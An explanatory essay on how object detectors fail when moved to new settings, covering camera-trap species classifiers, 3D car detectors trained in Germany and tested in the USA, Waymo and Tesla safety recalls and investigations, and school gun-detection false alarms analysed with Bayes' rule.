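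Simulated animals can help when there are too few photographs of a species to cut animals from. Beery, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, added computer-rendered deer to a camera-trap dataset in which deer were rare. The classifier's error on real deer fell considerably. More simulated images helped, and the benefit was greatest when the deer varied widely in pose, lighting and body model, as expected from the work on domain randomisation.

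Ecologists have relied more on dividing the task between two models. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, warned that a classifier's accuracy could fall "catastrophically" in a new region because the backgrounds change and some of the species are new to it. They proposed first running a general detector that finds animals without identifying their species. The ecologist then labels a modest number of images from the new region and trains a classifier on the cropped animals. The category "animal" carries over between regions better than any one species does, and cropping removes most of the unfamiliar background. Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, found that cropping raised macro F1 by around 25% on a large dataset with many rare species.

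*WildIng* (2026) tests a larger move, between the African savanna and the deserts and woodlands of the American Southwest, so species, vegetation and cameras all change together. This is also a test of classification, and it is easier than real use in one respect. The African images are limited to crops that MegaDetector found with a confidence above 0.7, from images with a single animal, so the test excludes animals that the detector missed and animals in herds. If the detector finds 90% of the animals at a new site and the classifier names 80% of those correctly, the ecologist gets the right species for only 72% of the animals.

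### Car detectors moved between Germany and the United States

A new camera-trap site differs from the old one in many ways. When researchers tested 3D car detectors in a different country from the one they were trained in, most of the loss in accuracy came from differences in car size.

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) compared five driving datasets, one recorded in Germany and four in the United States. The detectors estimated each car's 3D position and size from lidar data. Accuracy dropped sharply when a detector trained in one country ran in the other. The researchers then corrected only the size of each predicted box. From this and related tests, they concluded that the difference in car sizes was the main obstacle.

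In their sales figures, the average car sold in Germany was 1.49 metres high, 1.79 wide and 4.40 long, while the average car sold in the United States was 1.75 high, 1.93 wide and 5.15 long. Lidar registers only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the sizes it learned in training. If it puts an average German box exactly in the middle of an average American car, the box has a volume of 11.7 cubic metres and the car's true box 17.4, so the IoU is 11.7 / 17.4 = 0.67. The usual threshold for cars is 0.7, so the test counts a false alarm and a missed car even though the detector located the car's centre correctly.

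Viewed from above, the same two boxes have an IoU of 0.79 and pass. So a detector moved to another country can look much better or worse depending on whether the test includes height.

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* tried two corrections. The simpler one adds the average difference between the countries to every predicted box. The other, statistical normalisation, changes the training data:

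1. Subtract the average car size in the training country from the average in the new one. From Germany to the United States, the difference is about 0.26 metres in height, 0.15 in width and 0.75 in length.
2. Enlarge every labelled training box by these amounts, and stretch the lidar points inside it to fit.
3. Fine-tune the detector on the altered recordings.

This requires no labelled recordings from the new country. The sales figures alone gave a clear improvement, though sizes measured in the new dataset worked slightly better. Both corrections helped less, and sometimes made detection worse, between American datasets, where car sizes differ less.

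*ST3D* (Yang et al., 2021) reports results for a detector trained on Waymo's American recordings and tested on KITTI, a German dataset. Without any correction, its AP for 3D boxes was 27.5, compared with 73.5 for the same detector trained on German data. Statistical normalisation raised it to 59.2, closing 69% of the gap. For boxes viewed from above, AP rose from 67.6 to 79.0, compared with 83.3 for the detector trained on German data, closing 72% of a much smaller gap. Randomly resizing the training cars, an ordinary augmentation, also recovered much of the loss without using any information about the size of German cars.

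Few augmentations do as well on a real change of location. This one works because the researchers had identified what had changed and could describe it with three numbers, but no such correction exists for nighttime images.

### Waymo's flood and construction-zone recalls

Waymo's driverless taxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, and the company has more simulated and recorded edge cases to train on than almost anyone. Its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, are the best public record of how the taxis still fail.

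On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the car did detect the water, training the detector on more floods might not have prevented the incident. The report's space for the cause is blank, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the depth or recognized it and continued anyway.

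Waymo's first remedy was to tighten the operating limits rather than retrain anything. On the same day, it changed its maps and tightened its weather rules to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May, the company was still developing the final remedy.

The second recall covers 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. In six, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so perception failed, at least in part. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo states that these cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear whether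 perception, planning or both failed.

Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down whenever the car may be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

The repair did not last, and in November Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had just barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country. The company said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into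 closed freeway lanes* reports that the California regulator counted three cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions.

This is weak before-and-after evidence, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many construction zones the cars passed correctly before and after June. The failure rate may have fallen a great deal, but the record shows that it did not fall to zero. The record also fits the heavy-tail argument, since ramp signs, gaps between cones and closed lanes are different causes of the same mistake, and fixing some of them left others.

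The school-bus recall of December 2025 is a similar case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing lights, then moved off too early. The cars had presumably detected the bus, since they braked for it, so the fault probably lay in what they did next or in how they interpreted the lights and stop arm. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's update failed, because most of the violations it knows of happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

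A further recall in November shows that a detector's job extends beyond single images. One car followed a police officer's hand signals at a junction until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and then had a collision. Perfect detection in every frame that showed the officer would not have prevented the collision.

### Waymo's overall crash record

This doesn't mean the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo calculates from 170 million driverless miles that its cars are 13 times safer than people in crashes involving pedestrians, the Los Angeles Times reports. That is about 92% fewer such crashes.

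Kusano and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, describe the method behind such comparisons in a study of the company's first 56.7 million miles. They took human crash rates from police reports in the same cities and adjusted them for injuries not reported to the police. They also weighted the human rates towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because a mile in a busy centre carries more risk than one in a suburb. On this basis, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

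The study compared driving only on ordinary streets, so it doesn't measure performance in freeway construction zones. Even on ordinary streets, a crash rate depends on several kinds of sensor, the maps, the planning software, the operating limits and the remote staff, so it can't isolate the effect of any training technique. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still fail regularly in one rare situation, just as a detector can miss every car in low sun with little change in its mAP.

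### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns perception more directly. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes on public roads under a human driver's supervision, using only cameras. In 2021, when Tesla began removing radar from its cars, it added a run-time check on the camera input that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

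NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's own records contained more crashes of this kind, and in each one the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

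The check and the detector seem to have failed together, which is the worst case for a driver relying on both.

Tesla began work on an update to the check in June 2024. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. There is no published count of crashes that the original check did prevent. NHTSA says that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may also have led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes can't be used to calculate a rate.

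The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requesting data that incident records lack. Tesla has to report monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would allow incident rates to be calculated. It also has to give the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, or the nearest test data it has. If NHTSA publishes the answers, they could provide a rare direct measurement of the gap between detection performance in good and bad conditions for a system that millions of cars can run. NHTSA also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

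### Gun detectors in American schools

Some American schools run software on their security cameras that looks for guns and alerts staff. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead and then killed himself. The school's system, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm for his gun. The school district said the software could not recognise the weapon because of where he was relative to the cameras. More varied training images can't help when the gun is hidden or only a few pixels wide, but more or better-placed cameras might.

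Omnilert's software made the opposite error in Baltimore County in October 2025, when it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a crumpled bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. The school said that security staff had already checked the images and cancelled the alert, but that the principal did not know this and passed the report on.

Two incidents can't establish how accurate the software is. But false alarms like the one in Baltimore County are what one should expect even from a very accurate detector, because guns are so rare in schools. Let b be the share of sightings that involve a gun, s the share of guns that trigger an alarm, and f the share of harmless sightings that do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

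p(gun | alarm) = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Suppose the detector catches 99% of visible guns and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless sightings, where a sighting means one person passing one camera. If 1 sighting in 10 million involves a gun, then 10 million sightings will produce about one real alarm and 100 false ones. Only about 1% of alarms will be real, even though the detector is right about 99.999% of harmless sightings, because harmless sightings are so much more common than guns.

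For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million. A developer can raise the confidence threshold, but then the detector misses more guns. Adding photographs of crisp bags to the training set as harmless examples should reduce that mistake, but umbrellas or drills may still cause false alarms. Correcting the scores for the true frequency of guns, as one would after rebalancing, makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't help the detector distinguish guns from other objects.

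Human review helps far more. If reviewers reject 99% of false alarms and pass 95% of real alarms, about one false alarm remains for each real one. But in Baltimore County, police responded to a false alarm even though reviewers had correctly rejected it.
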